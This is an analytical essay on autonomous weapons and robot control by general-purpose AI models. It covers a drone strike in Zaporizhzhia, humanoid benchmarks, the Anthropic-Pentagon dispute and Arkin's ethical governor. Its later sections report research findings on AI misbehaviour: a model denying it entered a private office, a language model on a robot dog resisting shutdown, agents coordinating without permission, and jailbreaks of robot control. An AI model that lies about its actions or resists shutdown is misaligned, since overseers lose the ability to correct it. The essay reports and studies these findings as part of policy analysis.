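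One Russian attack is better documented. On July 6, 2026, about six small drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. One of them missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. Early reports gave two dead and nine injured, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit* (2026). The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48.

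*The New York Times* published an investigation of the attack on August 24. Ukrainian specialists who examined the wreckage found video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Two of the drones contained a small computer that Nvidia sells to students and developers from $249. The computer was unencrypted, so the specialists could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that specified what to attack. They concluded that the drone had most likely aimed for the station's propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

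This is much stronger evidence than the Libyan report, because investigators had the machine and its software. It still comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in showing that Russia uses such weapons. The identification of the propane tanks is also an inference from what the software had learned to recognise.

It is also unclear how much the machine's choice contributed to the deaths. Russian operators had already decided to attack a petrol station near people's homes. The software apparently chose an object there and missed it, so it had not selected the people who died. A piloted drone or an artillery shell aimed at the same tanks might have missed too. But no operator could see the people by the wall and turn the drone away, and that may have mattered more than the software's choice of target.

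### Why outsiders can rarely tell

An autonomous drone looks the same as a piloted one and leaves the same kind of damage. Kallenborn said of Libya that a Kargu-2 would look identical in either mode because autonomy is "a matter of programming". A witness on the ground cannot see whether a drone is receiving commands. Video does not settle the question either, because a drone may fly straight at a truck whether a pilot or a classifier is guiding it.

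Investigators who recover a drone need to know whether an operator could have controlled it and whether its software could have chosen the target. If the antenna is missing, an operator could not have controlled the drone, but it may have flown to fixed coordinates. Finding recognition software shows that the drone could have chosen the target, though a pilot may have marked the target before the software took over. The Zaporizhzhia drones had no antenna and their code was readable, and *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) focuses on this combination.

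Such a combination is probably rare. A drone that hits its target usually destroys much of the evidence, so investigators learn most from failures. Russia could encrypt the next computer or add an unused antenna. Many weapons can also switch modes between missions or during one. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) write in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition widely used in Ukraine, reportedly has autonomous targeting. Even if it does, that would not show which Lancet strikes used it.

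A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that AI has no equivalent test, because researchers cannot yet interpret a neural network well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. Even if inspectors understood every line of a drone's software, they would still need a record of who gave which command on the day of an attack.

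The shortage of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that few have occurred, but it is still some evidence. Tens of thousands of drones have crashed or failed in Ukraine, and both armies study the wreckage. If most of those drones had carried software that selected targets without an operator, someone would probably have made more of it public by now.

### How much of the killing machines have chosen

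The documented minimum death toll from autonomous targeting is very small. The Zaporizhzhia attack killed three people, though the software had apparently selected propane tanks. The Libyan report adds no confirmed deaths. During the November 2026 treaty talks, campaigners said that such drones were already in use in a few places but that armies had not deployed them widely, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Their claim that deployment is not widespread is fairly credible, because campaigners for a ban have good reason to emphasise how common these weapons are.

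By comparison, Ukrainian drones hit more than 200,000 targets in June 2026 alone and killed or wounded nearly 30,000 Russian troops, according to StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026). The figures probably come from Ukrainian claims and may be too high. If software had chosen one in a thousand of those targets, it would have chosen 200 that month. At the average rate, those strikes would have killed or wounded about 30 people, and observers outside the two armies might not have noticed that software chose the targets.

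AI has probably contributed to far more deaths by helping drones hit targets that people chose than by choosing targets itself. At the midpoints of the CSIS ranges, 100 drones would hit 15 targets without terminal guidance and 75 with it. Without guidance, the same drones would therefore have missed 60 of those 75 targets, or 80%. This is an upper estimate of what the software adds, because the army might have sent more drones if it had no guidance. A ban on machine selection of targets would leave most of this effect in place.

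Software can also influence who dies without controlling a weapon. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Israel's Lavender among command systems already in use, and they count tools that advise on lethal force as AI weapons even when a person gives the order. If a commander approves a list of targets that a machine drew up, the machine helped select them, but under most governments' definitions the attack would not count as autonomous. Any count of deaths from machine selection depends heavily on whether it includes such cases.

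None of the known cases required more than narrow AI. Azhnyuk told NPR that his drones' software is "very different" from the language model Claude, or even from a Tesla's self-driving system. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that a drone's computer compares camera images with stored examples and steers towards a match, without understanding the situation as an operator does. The Zaporizhzhia drones seem to have worked the same way, using a computer that costs less than many phones.

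The Zaporizhzhia attack therefore counts against the necessity claim at level 2, but the evidence for runaway behaviour (level 3) is weaker. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said in October 2026 that "humanity is losing control", though he called this a subjective opinion (TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*). The drones that flew to Zaporizhzhia had no radio link, so they could not have been recalled, but nobody is known to have wanted to recall them. As far as investigators could tell, the drones were attacking the place where their operators had sent them.

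## How well general-purpose models run robots, and how they fail

The drones that struck Zaporizhzhia ran software that could do little more than match images. A general-purpose model could let a robot work out what an order implies in a place it has never seen. Engineers have been connecting such models to robots since 2022, and by late 2026 some language models could walk a simulated humanoid around obstacles without a mistake. These trials show which physical abilities robots have gained without AGI. They also help answer the harder question of whether broader ability makes an armed machine safer or gives it more ways to go wrong.

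### From camera image to motor command

A robot's motors need a stream of numbers, such as the angle each joint should reach next. A general-purpose model given a camera image and an instruction like "clean up the spill" usually produces text, which has to be converted into those numbers.

Google's SayCan, released in April 2022, used a language model only as a planner. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes how the model split a job into steps, such as getting a rag and going to the spill, and used its broad knowledge to infer that a placemat would make a poor rag. Other software had to produce the movements for each step, which turned out to be harder than planning.

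In 2023 Google researchers built RT-2, the first vision-language-action model, by taking a language model that could process images and training it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. A vision-language-action model takes an image and an instruction and directly outputs the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. The largest version of RT-2 had 55 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. It ran on four chips outside the robot and sent the robot only one to three commands a second. Later models of this type are smaller and much faster. For example, π0 has 3.3 billion parameters and takes 73 milliseconds to produce one second of movement. But small models are worse at long plans and unfamiliar settings.

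Many humanoids therefore use a large model to plan and a vision-language-action model to control movement, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*, the American company Figure uses three networks. One handles language and planning, one turns sensor readings into joint movements 200 times a second, and a very small one corrects the robot's balance 1,000 times a second.

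A language model can also control a robot directly, by writing code or stating exactly where the gripper should go. In July 2026 Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained. On LIBERO, a test with a robot arm, the best general-purpose model succeeded 5.5% of the time, against 86% for a specialised one. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two months later. When the evaluator Robocurve tested how well models could get a robot to put a block in a bowl, Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded 5% of the time and Astra 95%.

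Astra still pauses for seconds at a time before it moves, and is far too large to run on a robot. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, says engineers will probably overcome such delays. It also says language models may for now be less reliable than established robotic systems, which matters most where safety is at stake.

The need for an outside computer also limits the danger. A robot that depends on a distant data centre would be of little use as a weapon on a front where both armies jam radio links. A smaller model on board would keep working, but it would lack some of the large model's generality. Engineers may shrink the models or improve the chips, so this trade-off could weaken within a few years.

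### Ten tasks for a simulated humanoid

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of language models not built for robots. The firm gave each model control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model wrote and ran code to direct its movements, while a separate controller kept the robot upright.

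For each of ten tasks, a model first had five practice episodes in different scenes. It could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. It started each new scene with the same copy of its notes and code from practice, so it could not use what it learned in one scored scene in the next. Complete success earned 100 points, and partial progress earned fewer.

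OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first out of nine models, averaging 71.0 points and succeeding completely in 61 of its 100 episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded completely in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Results varied greatly by task.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Walk to a goal without moving any packages | All nine models succeeded in every episode |
| Play a melody on a toy piano | Most models succeeded in most episodes, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all ten |
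| Add a number on an abacus | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all ten |
| Fit a part onto a cart on a conveyor | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all ten |
| Carry a box to a shelf | Every success came from pressing the box between the palms |
| Put a dish in a dishwasher rack | Five successes in 90 episodes across all models |
| Load laundry into a washing machine | No model got a single item in |

The other three tasks were making a chess move, pouring water through a coffee dripper and watering plants. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every episode of the walking, piano, abacus and conveyor tasks, which account for 40 of its 61 successes. On the remaining six tasks it succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes, or 35%. Its overall success rate of 61% therefore combines very reliable walking and key-pressing with very little ability to pick up a plate.

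Poor grasping is a serious problem for a robot that has to repair itself, but much less of a problem for a weapon, because an army can mount a gun on a machine without hands.

In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis told the models that the dish was fragile. Seven of the nine still broke it at least once, according to Laurente-Ticong, so a model can evidently process a warning but lack the control to act on it.

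The software connecting a model to a robot can matter as much as the model. Laurente-Ticong describes a Robocurve experiment in which Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in five of ten attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. With new software that let it change speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all ten, with a median time of four minutes, and the average computing cost fell from $164.34 to $12.72 per attempt. The improvement is large, though ten attempts is a small sample. It suggests that someone could make a robot considerably more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, without a better model.

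The choice of tasks also affects the score. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examines RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks on which GPT-6 Astra briefly beat specialised robot models. Astra did very well on tasks that required some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles into the largest possible number, and badly on tasks that required precision, such as putting tubes into a rack. Another model might have come first if RoboDojo had included a couple more precision tasks. Similarly, if Artificial Analysis had replaced its walking task with a second laundry task, Astra might have had 51 successes instead of 61.

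Simulations also leave out much of what stops real robots. A Fauna Robotics robot walked well on almost every surface, but not on one very rough carpet. The ten-task test does not measure how the models would cope with worn joints, a lost connection or a person trying to trick them.

### Metal brackets at Mercedes-Benz

Google DeepMind has tested a robot-control model in working factories. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented it on November 10 as DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), the model controlled Apollo 2, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik, on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle required. It corrected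 gaps in the trays by itself and had a success rate of 96%.

Unlike the simulation, this trial involved real metal, lighting and a production schedule, but it covered only one job. Apptronik's chief executive said the models had improved greatly in a few weeks of additional training, so the result is much better evidence of how well a general system can learn a particular job than of how it would handle a job it had not trained for. The figures come from DeepMind, which describes the trial as a pilot test.

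UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that Kanishka Rao, a DeepMind director, expects the last 4% to be hard to close. Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, said developers have to choose between the highest accuracy at specific jobs and the ability to do many. Her remark suggests that general intelligence and reliability may not arrive together.

If the 96% success rate applied to each bracket, a line that handled 10,000 brackets a day would have 400 failures. A car factory might not accept that rate, but it is higher than the 90% that Russell thought enough for an autonomous weapon. The comparison is limited because a success rate doesn't measure how serious the failures are, and hitting the wrong vehicle can't be undone the way dropping a bracket can.

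### Dexterity, long jobs and repairs

Success with robotic hands still varies widely by task. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports DeepMind's figures for the previous version, from July 2026. With five-fingered hands, Apollo succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. It tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts, closed a ziplock bag in 40% and used a dustpan in 32%. DeepMind says the November version succeeds 30 to 100% more often than its predecessors, depending on the task. If that held for screwing in a bulb, the rate would now be between 47% and 72%.

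Some skills have come faster than experts expected. One roboticist devised a test of household tasks that he thought would need new methods, and robots beat it within months. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he said he had expected a robot to need a sense of force to insert a key or spread peanut butter. The company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone, by giving the model more demonstrations. This is evidence against Brooks's prediction that dexterity would depend on touch, though only for those tasks. A person had to demonstrate each task hundreds of times by operating the robot by remote control, so the robots did not work out the skills themselves.

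Developers are trying to reduce that work. In August 2026 the startups Generalist and Skild each showed a model that could perform a task after one human demonstration. When Generalist's model had to put a block in a bowl covered with paper, it removed the paper without being told to.

Figure tested its robot in 30 homes it had never entered, where it tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. In the company's own comparison, reported in Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, the robot completed 56% of tasks in full, while a similar model without the same early training on human behaviour completed 9%.

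Long jobs are hard because errors accumulate. In January 2026 Figure showed a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions over four minutes, without human help. The Decoder points out that Figure gave no error rate and did not say how many attempts it took to get the film. If any single failure ended the job, a robot that succeeded at each action 96% of the time would finish about 8% of its attempts. To finish half of them, it would have to succeed at each action 98.9% of the time.

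A robot that can recover from mistakes does much better than this, and both Figure and DeepMind report some recovery. DeepMind also says its July models can automate chores with hundreds of steps. But even those chores are short compared with the months or years a level 4 robot would have to last.

Robots are even further from being able to do repairs, so the abilities that level 4 needs most have the least evidence behind them. None of the tasks above involved a robot repairing itself or another robot, although unscrewing a bulb and fitting a part onto a cart use a few of the same skills. Finding a fault may be harder than fixing it. Some older Agility Robotics machines occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had flexed out of position over time. A self-sustaining robot would have to trace such a fault without an engineer's help, perhaps while its own body was failing.

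Most robots used in industry have none of these new abilities. The research group Epoch AI notes that the large majority follow a script or a human operator. The trials cover the best machines of 2026, which people are unlikely to meet.

### Safe answers, unsafe actions

A model that chooses the right action in text may still fail to carry it out when it controls a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models almost always chose a safe and honest response when the situations were described in text. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much worse. Haiku 5.5, a small model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

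The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so that rate does not predict how often a household robot would hand out knives. The gap between text and action still matters because written questions are the easiest way to test a model, and Haiku would presumably have answered correctly if a developer had asked whether toddlers should have knives.

In 62 of 100 simulations, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. A simple drone's image classifier can misidentify what it sees, but it doesn't report on its own actions. People who supervise a general-purpose robot may rely partly on the robot's reports, and a false one could keep them from correcting it.

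Robots that take instructions in language can also be jailbroken, meaning that an attacker words an instruction to get the AI system to do something it should refuse. In a robot, the result is a physical act. DeepMind released a set of 1,500 such prompts with Gemini Robotics 2.5 and had its language model Gemini 4 Argon supervise the robot's decisions. Infobae reports the system's resistance as 99.5%, up from 82% for an earlier model, while UA.News reports 98.8%, up from 73.5%. At 98.8%, 18 of the 1,500 prompts would still succeed, and an attacker who finds one that works can reuse it on every robot with the same software.

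DeepMind also reports that a method that checks the robot's reasoning while it acts raised safe completion of tasks by 43% when people were nearby. So general-purpose models can help prevent accidents as well as cause them.

### Aims nobody gave the machine

The evidence on whether robots have intent of their own is more mixed in 2026 than it was when Brooks thought they had none. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a language model running a robot dog sometimes acted to prevent its own shutdown. METR found in August 2026 that software agents had coordinated with each other without permission.

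Researchers disagree about how much these findings prove. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that much of the existing evidence does not show strong resistance when the request and the reasons for it are clear. It cites work at DeepMind in which clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in three leading models. If a clearer instruction stops the behaviour, the cause may be confusion about what people want rather than a wish to keep running.

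The difference between misunderstanding an order and pursuing a lasting aim matters less for runaway behaviour than for robots that nobody can stop. A machine that ignores a shutdown because it has misunderstood its orders is still out of its operators' control for as long as the misunderstanding lasts. But operators can clear up a misunderstanding much more easily than they can overcome a lasting aim. None of this evidence shows a robot that pursued such an aim for months.

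### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026, the US Department of Defense had a contract dispute with Anthropic, which already supplied it with the model Claude. The department wanted its AI suppliers to allow every lawful use of their models, but Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the reason in a statement on February 26, writing that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable.

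The department said it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to letting a private supplier decide how the armed forces use a product within the law. The two sides therefore disagreed less about the weapons than about who should set the limit. A contractual ban on a use binds the department even if its policy changes, while the limits in a contract permitting every lawful use change with the law.

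The talks failed. President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in March 2026. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures on March 26, but on April 8 an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law. Both cases were still open in mid-April. The courts were considering the government's powers and motives, and neither ruling settled how reliable the models are.

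On that technical point, the robot trials mostly support Anthropic's position. A model that breaks dishes after a warning, or acts less safely with a body than in text, is poorly suited to controlling a weapon without supervision. Anthropic has an interest in a reputation for caution, and its own programme produced some of this evidence, but the test by Artificial Analysis supports the same conclusion.

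The refusal covers only part of the problem. It would not have affected the drones at Zaporizhzhia, whose software was far simpler than Claude. Amodei's objection is also based on reliability, so it would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough. His position is therefore close to that of a roboticist who has defended autonomous weapons for many years.

### Arkin's case for more capable machines

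Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He saw more capable software as a way to reduce the danger, whereas people who say dangerous robots require artificial general intelligence treat intelligence as its source.

Arkin's argument begins with how people behave in war. He cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Fear and anger lead some soldiers to shoot too soon or to take revenge. People under stress also fit new information into what they already expect, which Arkin thought contributed to the American cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

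He argued that a robot does not have to protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching man is armed may fire to stay alive, but an army can let a robot wait and perhaps lose it. The robot could have better sensors and combine information from more sources. It could also record what the soldiers beside it do, which might discourage crimes.

Arkin proposed an ethical governor, a component that sits between the software that plans an attack and the weapon that carries it out. The governor first checks the planned attack against prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the rules for the mission, and blocks it if any of them applies. It also checks that the robot's orders call for the attack. It then looks for the combination of available weapons and firing positions that would do the least harm to civilians, and blocks the attack if the harm would still be excessive.

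He claimed only that the robot might do better than people, not that it would be perfect. He had in mind limited missions, such as clearing a building or countering a sniper, and did not think the robot would need a human range of moral judgement. His argument therefore does not depend on AGI. He has supported a moratorium until the machines can meet the required standard.

The governor's weakest point is the information it receives. A rule against attacking hospitals is useless if the software has labelled the hospital a barracks. Better perception would help, and perception has improved greatly since 2010. The problem of judging whether harm is excessive would remain, and researchers have no agreed way to test such judgements.

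A researcher can test whether software recognises an ambulance by showing it pictures of vehicles whose type is already known. A test of proportionality also needs correct answers, but experienced commanders and lawyers can disagree about them because the value of destroying a bridge, for example, depends on the rest of the campaign. If a panel judged 1,000 imagined attacks and agreed on 700, the researcher could score a machine on those 700, but the other 300 might include most of the decisions for which an army needs good judgement. Such a test would also face Russell's objection to the Lords committee that a laboratory cannot reproduce enough military situations.

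Greater capability also changes which failures are possible. A general-purpose model might recognise a surrender that a simple classifier would miss. But an enemy might also persuade it to hold its fire or attack its own side, and it might give a false account of what it had done. A separate governor could block some of these errors, though an attacker could try to deceive the governor too if it were a language model, as DeepMind's supervisor is. A short list of fixed rules would be harder to deceive but much less able to interpret a situation.

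Arkin could answer that soldiers also lie, panic and fall for tricks, and that critics should compare the machine's whole record with that of soldiers. That is a fair demand, but it makes the argument depend on measurements that would be difficult to make.

### What would show who is right

One useful test would put trained soldiers and a machine through the same simulated missions. The machine should act through a body, since Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that written answers poorly predict behavior. Some missions would include wounded soldiers, people surrendering and civilians who behave oddly. The developers should not see the missions beforehand. A hostile team that has studied the software should try to fool it in some of them.

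If Arkin is right, the machine would make fewer unlawful attacks than the soldiers, even against the hostile team, and its lead would grow as models improved. His critics would expect better scores on familiar missions but new failures whenever the models or the opponents changed. Both might be right in different places, since a machine could do better than people against warships in open water and worse in a crowded town.

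Simulated missions would not be enough to show that a weapon rarely attacks unlawfully, because a rare error may not appear in them. If a weapon made 3,000 attacks and none were unlawful, testers could be about 95% confident that its true rate of unlawful attacks was below one in 1,000, assuming the attacks were independent of each other and typical of later ones. Testers would have to start the count again after a major software update, and developers now release new models every few months.

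Comparing machines with soldiers also requires a figure for soldiers' unlawful attacks, and armies have no complete count of these. To make the comparison, investigators would need the sensor data, orders and results from a large sample of attacks by people and by machines on similar missions. The armed forces hold nearly all of those records, and an army at war has little reason to publish its mistakes.
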